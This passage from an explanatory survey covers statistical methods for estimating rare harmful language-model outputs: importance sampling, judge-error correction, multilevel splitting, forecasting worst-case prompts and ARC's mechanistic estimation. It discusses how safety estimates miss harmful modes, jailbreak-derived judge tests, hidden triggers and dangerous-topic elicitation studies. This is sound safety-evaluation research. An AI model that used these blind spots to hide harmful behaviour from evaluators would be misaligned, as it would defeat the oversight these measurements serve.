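Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on StrongREJECT requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 draws per run and averaging five runs:

| Type of request | Rate from 10,000 plain draws | Angell and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method | Harmful share of the altered model's draws |
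|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% | 2.34% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% | 1.88% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% | 0.39% |

The last column suggests that this wasn't a fair test of Angell and colleagues' method. For two of the three types, the altered model wrote harmful answers less often than the original, so it can't have been well tuned. The results also don't show that Liu and colleagues' method has an advantage over plain sampling. It was off by 14%, 16% and 26%, while the average of five plain runs of the same size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%.

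The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Source of the draws | Preparation | Lowest rate with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Less safe version of the model | Choosing settings on some of the requests | About 1 in 10,000, from 10,000 plain draws |
| Yang and colleagues | Trained copy of the model | 38,400 texts for each single-word event | 1 in a billion for single words, 1 in 16,000 for profanity |
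| Liu and colleagues | Original model, with some openings copied | None | About 1 in 80,000, from a million plain draws |

### Half the harm can go missing

Suppose a prompt has two harmful modes, D and E, each with probability 0.00005 under p, so the true harm rate is 1 in 10,000. The altered model writes a D answer with probability 0.5 and an E answer with probability 0.000001. Each D answer then has weight 0.00005/0.5 = 0.0001, and each E answer has weight 0.00005/0.000001 = 50.

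A developer who does one run of 500 draws will almost certainly report about half the true rate, because 99.95% of such runs contain no E answer. Those runs contain about 250 D answers and give an estimate close to 0.00005. About one run in 2,000 does contain an E answer, which adds 50/500 to the estimate and raises it to about 10%, a thousand times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased because these rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

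Nothing in an ordinary run reveals the problem:

- The standard error computed from the draws is only 4.5% of the estimate, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.000046 to 0.000054 and excludes the true rate.
- All the D answers have the same weight, so the effective sample size of the harmful answers is as high as it can be.
- The weights of all 500 answers should average 1. Without E, the expected average is 0.99995, far too close to 1 to notice when random variation is about 0.045.
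- Repeated runs agree with each other, because they all miss E.

In this example, a 95% chance of seeing an E answer takes three million draws from the altered model but only 60,000 from the original. Angell and colleagues' blending of next-token probabilities doesn't prevent this. An equal blend keeps each token at least half as likely as under the original model, but the reductions multiply, so a 20-token answer can become up to about a million times rarer.

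The comparison with plain sampling probably wouldn't have revealed the error either, because 10,000 plain draws are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.0001 from one of 0.00005.

Yang and colleagues warn that undiscovered modes can make the true spread of the weights arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high. Their KL penalty doesn't solve this, because KL(s, p) penalises a missing mode only weakly. They chose this direction of the KL divergence because a divergence that strongly penalises missing modes is hardest to estimate reliably when modes are missing.

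Markov chains have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues tested a method by Dorman and colleagues (2026) that runs chains biased towards the event. The chains never produced any of the three tested events with rates below about 1 in 100,000. Chains that have all missed the same event can still pass the standard Gelman–Rubin test, because it checks whether separate chains agree with each other.

Liu and colleagues report a case where an estimate did miss much of the harm. They configured each method for stories above a strict toxicity threshold, then reused the same draws with a lower threshold. The reference rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues' method was accurate to 3% at the first threshold but underestimated the rate by 58% at the second, because its proposal rarely produced the milder stories that only the lower threshold counted. The weighted ensemble, whose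 draws come from the original model, was off by about 1% with its best grouping.

### Checks that can find a missing mode

The most useful check needs a harmful answer from another source, such as plain sampling, red-teaming or a user's report. The developer computes p(x)/s(x) for that answer and compares it with the weights in the sample. In the example, an E answer has a weight of 50 and every harmful answer in the sample has a weight of 0.0001, so one E answer is enough to reveal the gap. Real weights also vary within a mode, so only a large difference is informative. Zhao and colleagues' upper bound on log Z uses an exact sample from q for the same purpose.

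A second check is to sample from proposals built in different ways. If another altered model often produces E answers, combining the two sets of draws corrects the estimate. Agreement between the proposals is weaker evidence, because they may miss the same modes.

If half the draws come from the original model and the weights are computed for this mixture, no weight can exceed 2, so the occasional estimate of 10% disappears. But a set of 500 draws would still contain an E answer only about 1.3% of the time, so the usual estimate would still be half the true rate.

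Yang and colleagues recommend training the proposal on a condition that is too broad rather than too narrow. A broad condition wastes draws on harmless answers, which the judge discards, while a narrow one leaves out harmful answers, which creates huge weights. In a preliminary test, they trained a proposal to produce one word, then widened the event to include other words. The error grew as the event broadened beyond the original word.

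### Judge errors at very small rates

All these methods estimate how often the judge labels an answer harmful, which may differ greatly from how often answers are harmful. If the judge catches a fraction c of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of safe ones, then

measured rate = c · Z + f · (1 − Z).

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this formula to monitor rule-breaking content on Pinterest. When Z is small, f matters much more than c. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. At a true rate of one in a million, the same judge would flag answers at about 1,000 times the true rate.

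Judges' measured error rates are often far above 0.1%. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 624 answers from jailbreak attempts. A StrongREJECT grading rubric flagged 11.2% of the safe answers as harmful, and the best judge flagged 2.3%. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge flagged 43 of 314 safe answers, often because of their topic. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judges give high harm scores to replies that promise instructions but contain none.

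Plain refusals are easier to judge than the many borderline answers in those test sets, and Angell and colleagues' results give some idea of how much easier. Their judge flagged at least one of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 answers for only 17.9% of the requests. If all safe answers were equally likely to be flagged by mistake, f could be at most about 2 in 100,000. That error rate would add at most 20% to a rate of 1 in 10,000, but it could make a rate of one in a million look 21 times as high.

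The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the formula for Z:

Z = (measured rate − f)/(c − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in c and f. But for tiny rates, the correction requires a very precise value of f. Showing that f is below one in a million would take about three million answers that people have confirmed are safe, with none of them falsely flagged.

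Importance sampling makes a direct check more practical. In the example with modes D and E, people would need to read only the 250 or so flagged answers in a run of 500. With plain sampling, it would take a million draws to find about 100 harmful answers, and people would also have to read about 1,000 harmless answers wrongly flagged by a judge with f = 0.1%.

Reviewers should read the flagged answers with the largest weights first. An ordinary harmless answer has a weight of about 2 in this example, so one false flag adds 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true harm rate. A flagged answer with a large weight can also be a truly harmful one from a missed mode, and only reading it can show whether the flag is correct. When their measured rate suddenly rises, Dobi and colleagues similarly send experts the flagged items that most influence the estimate.

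Reading the flagged answers doesn't reveal harm that the judge missed, so people would have to read a sample of the unflagged answers too. If the judge misses 10% of harmful answers at random, the estimate is only 10% too low. But if it never recognises E answers as harmful, the estimate omits E, even when the proposal produces them often. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested judges of customer-transaction agents, notes that no correction can recover the true rate when a judge flags nothing.

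## Estimating how often random prompts trigger a rare behaviour

A developer also needs to know how often harm occurs across all the prompts that users might send. This overall rate is the average of the per-prompt rates. An average of one in a million could mean that every prompt gives a harmful answer once in a million draws, so nobody can get one on demand. It could also mean that one prompt in a million gives a harmful answer every time, so anyone who knows that prompt can get a harmful answer whenever they want.

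This section is mainly about the second kind of risk. Here p is a distribution over prompts, and Z is the probability that a prompt drawn from p triggers the behaviour.

### Rare tokens in small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of the problem, in which the behaviour is outputting one particular token immediately after the prompt. It uses three small language models that always output the token with the highest logit. The prompts are eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings or random English words, with every token drawn independently.

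Wu and Hilton ran 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, for each model and kind of prompt to get reference rates. They then picked 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first draws each token of the prompt independently, favouring tokens that raise a linear approximation of the target's logit. The second runs a Metropolis–Hastings chain that converges to a tilted distribution over prompts, with the target's logit as the reward.

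The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity, so they can give an estimate without finding any prompt that produces the target. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the activations just before the output layer and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.

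QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose both parts are extreme on the same 0.1% of prompts, where each is independently positive or negative with equal probability, and the target appears when both are extreme and positive. The parts are uncorrelated, and the true rate is 1 in 4,000, but QLD would estimate (1/2,000)², or 1 in 4 million.

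To score an estimate Ẑ, Wu and Hilton used the loss

Z/Ẑ − ln(Z/Ẑ) − 1.

An exact estimate has a loss of 0, a tenfold overestimate 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate 6.7. Because the loss is infinite when the estimate Ẑ is zero, each estimate was first replaced with aẐᶜ + b, with a, b and c chosen to fit the reference rates. Both importance samplers had lower loss than QLD, and the Gaussian fit was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token. The importance sampler with independent tokens did better on the smaller models, and the one using a Markov chain did better on the larger ones.

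Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling can't always be the best method. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, which is a 256-bit string. The hash function is infeasible to invert, so no search will find a prompt that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that output's probability. The same reasoning could in principle be used to estimate how often a hidden trigger occurs, even if no search can find it.

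### Six levels of one in ten

Multilevel splitting is an older method for rare events, which writes a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones. It needs a score s(x) that shows how close a prompt comes to triggering the behaviour. With rising thresholds L₁ to L_K, where L_K marks the behaviour itself,

Z = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_(K−1)).

A typical version works as follows:

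1. Draw 1,000 prompts from p and set the first threshold so that the best 100 pass.
2. Start a Markov chain from each of these 100 and run it for nine steps. The chain makes random changes that preserve p, but rejects any that take the score below the threshold. This gives 1,000 prompts above the threshold.
3. Set the next threshold so that the best 100 of these pass, and repeat until the threshold reaches the behaviour.

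Six levels with a probability of 0.1 each give an overall probability of one in a million. The program evaluates 1,000 prompts for the first level and 900 for each of the other five, or 5,500 in total. If all the prompts at each level were independent, the relative standard error would be about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 19 million draws to match that. In practice the error is larger, because the prompts in a chain resemble each other.

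Splitting can miss a mode if the prompts around it have low scores. Suppose the behaviour has two modes, F and G, each with a probability of one in two million, so Z is one in a million. The score rises gradually as prompts get closer to F. Near G, only the G prompts themselves score highly. The prompts around them all score in the bottom 90%, so the first threshold removes them. After that, a chain can reach G only by jumping straight into it.

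The first 1,000 draws include a G prompt in about one run in 2,000. In the other runs, the program follows F alone and reports about half the true rate. When the program draws a G prompt, the prompt passes every threshold and its descendants soon take over, so the estimate is about one in 1,000, a thousand times too high. As with importance sampling in the previous section, repeated runs would agree with each other because nearly all of them miss G.

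### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, applies splitting to Wu and Hilton's test problems. Its method, GA-AMLS, changes activations near the output layer instead of changing the prompt. Activations vary continuously, so the chain can make small changes, which is difficult with text. The score is the target's logit minus the highest competing logit.

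The chain also needs a probability distribution over activations. GA-AMLS fits a heavy-tailed distribution to each coordinate and treats the coordinates as independent after rescaling. It then estimates the rate under the fitted distribution, which may assign probability to activations that no prompt produces. On hexadecimal prompts, some estimates were far too low, which the paper attributes to a poor fit in the tails.

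The paper also criticises the earlier scoring. Wu and Hilton's correction uses the reference rates, which nobody would have for a real rare harm. It also hides failures, since an estimate of zero becomes b, a sensible guess fitted to the answers. The proposed loss needs no such correction:

the integral of (t − Z)/(t + ε)^α from t = Z to t = Ẑ.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when Ẑ is zero, and α sets how much more heavily underestimates are penalised than overestimates. When ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, while setting α = 1.5 penalises tenfold underestimates and overestimates equally. A further weight makes errors on common and rare tokens count about equally.

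The ranking depends on α. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The importance samplers often returned zero for those tokens. Overestimating may suit a developer who fears missing a harm more than raising a false alarm, but QLD is not guaranteed to overestimate on another model.

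The reference rates are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured rate has a standard error of nearly 50%.

### Answers that don't stop

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) applied splitting to much larger models. Its method, RARETRAP, needs only the model's answers. It draws 200 Gaussian random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the token embeddings of a second model, the surrogate. Splitting then works on the 200 numbers, which vary continuously.

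The researchers tested ten open models for two behaviours, writing at least 20,000 tokens and repeating the same phrases almost endlessly. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for very long answers. The table shows how often some of the models wrote 20,000 tokens or more:

| Model | Prompts from the model's own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
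| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | not tested | 0.034% |

Switching the surrogate changed Nemotron-Nano's rate by a factor of almost 60. Eshra and colleagues stress that each surrogate defines a different prompt distribution, so the rates can be used to compare models but not to predict what happens with real users. For Claude, the provider's safety filter also blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

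Many of these events weren't rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the first 200 draws were enough, and no test needed more than four levels. Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four settings, running it five times in each. Its average estimate fell within plain sampling's 95% confidence interval in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates that these comparisons cover.

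Answer length is also an unusually helpful score. For Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings, the thresholds were 440, 645 and 20,000 tokens, because a third of the answers longer than 645 tokens ran past 20,000. Many harms have no comparable score that shows when a prompt is close to triggering them. For example, a model may refuse two prompts in the same words even though one is a single word away from a working jailbreak.

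### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a single prompt's harm rate, as used in the previous section, its elicitation probability. They measure it on a few hundred prompts and forecast the largest value among many more prompts.

The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Let E be a prompt's elicitation probability, and let ψ = −log(−log E), which rises with E. The method assumes that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given ψ falls linearly with ψ in the tail. It fits a line to the ten highest values in the sample and extends it. The forecast value of −log E for the highest-E prompt among n therefore shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

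Suppose the line puts the worst of 100 prompts at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 at 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, for a tenfold increase in prompts. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 10^(−4.5), or about 1 in 32,000, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 2,400 for the worst of 100,000.

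Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because computing it takes only one run of the model. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the ψ values, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

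They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every prompt once. This chance can be high even when no single prompt has a high elicitation probability. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A smaller test used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

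The method assumes that the worst prompts in the small sample belong to the same smooth tail as the worst prompts in deployment. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by analogy with scaling laws for training language models and partly by a theorem that the maxima of many distributions approach one of three standard forms. That theorem concerns very large samples, and an isolated mode may not affect a small sample at all.

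Suppose that in the example above, one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the harmful answer almost certain. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the forecast for 100,000 prompts remains 1 in 2,400. But 100,000 prompts contain two such prompts on average, so the worst elicitation probability is probably close to 1.

Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the test sample. They also assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which an adversary who adapts to the model would violate.

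### Estimating without running the model

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, which wants to estimate such rates from the weights. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the network's structure that they are independent. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three separate rates takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

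The Center conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. According to its "matching sampling principle", each network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling would in the same time. The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not formally defined. Roughly, the algorithm may not assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Sampling does make that assumption, so it can overlook an isolated mode.

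Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It would imply, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. They prove a much narrower result, for multilayer perceptrons (simple layered networks) with random weights and Gaussian inputs.

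The method tracks the distribution of activations layer by layer, using cumulants to describe it. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the distribution is close to Gaussian and a few orders of cumulants describe it well.

The simplest case is one neuron that receives a standard Gaussian input and replaces negative values with zero. A formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

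Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width n with fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling, on average over the random weights. In experiments at width 256, with the same kind of neuron as in the example, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

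The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a value inside the network exceeds 3, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities near two in a million, the typical error was under 30%, while drawing that many samples would almost always give an estimate of zero. The method remained better than all the alternatives they tried down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

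### From random weights to trained ones

These rare events come from the smooth tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution. An unsafe mode that appears only after a particular prompt would be quite different, and a guarantee that averages over random weights gives little assurance about one network that contains such a mode. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make specific high-order cumulants important, which its algorithm would ignore. The algorithm would need "advice" about which ones to track, updated at every training step.

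They compare the random case to the base case of a proof by induction and expect the inductive step to be much harder. In 2025 the Center reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of weights, but modern language models have many trained layers.

A model's structure may also be hard to find from its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast algorithm can learn more from its code than from its outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, concludes that an estimation algorithm must therefore track the structure as it forms during training. It adds that the Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

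Real prompts pose a further problem because they don't follow a known formula. The Center plans to learn the prompt distribution from samples and use mechanistic analysis only on the model. The learned distribution could still miss a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the samples.

For now, this work is still on random networks. The Alignment Research Center is offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks' average outputs (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest with the Center, says the ultimate goal is to develop methods for trained networks, and calls this "remarkably hard".
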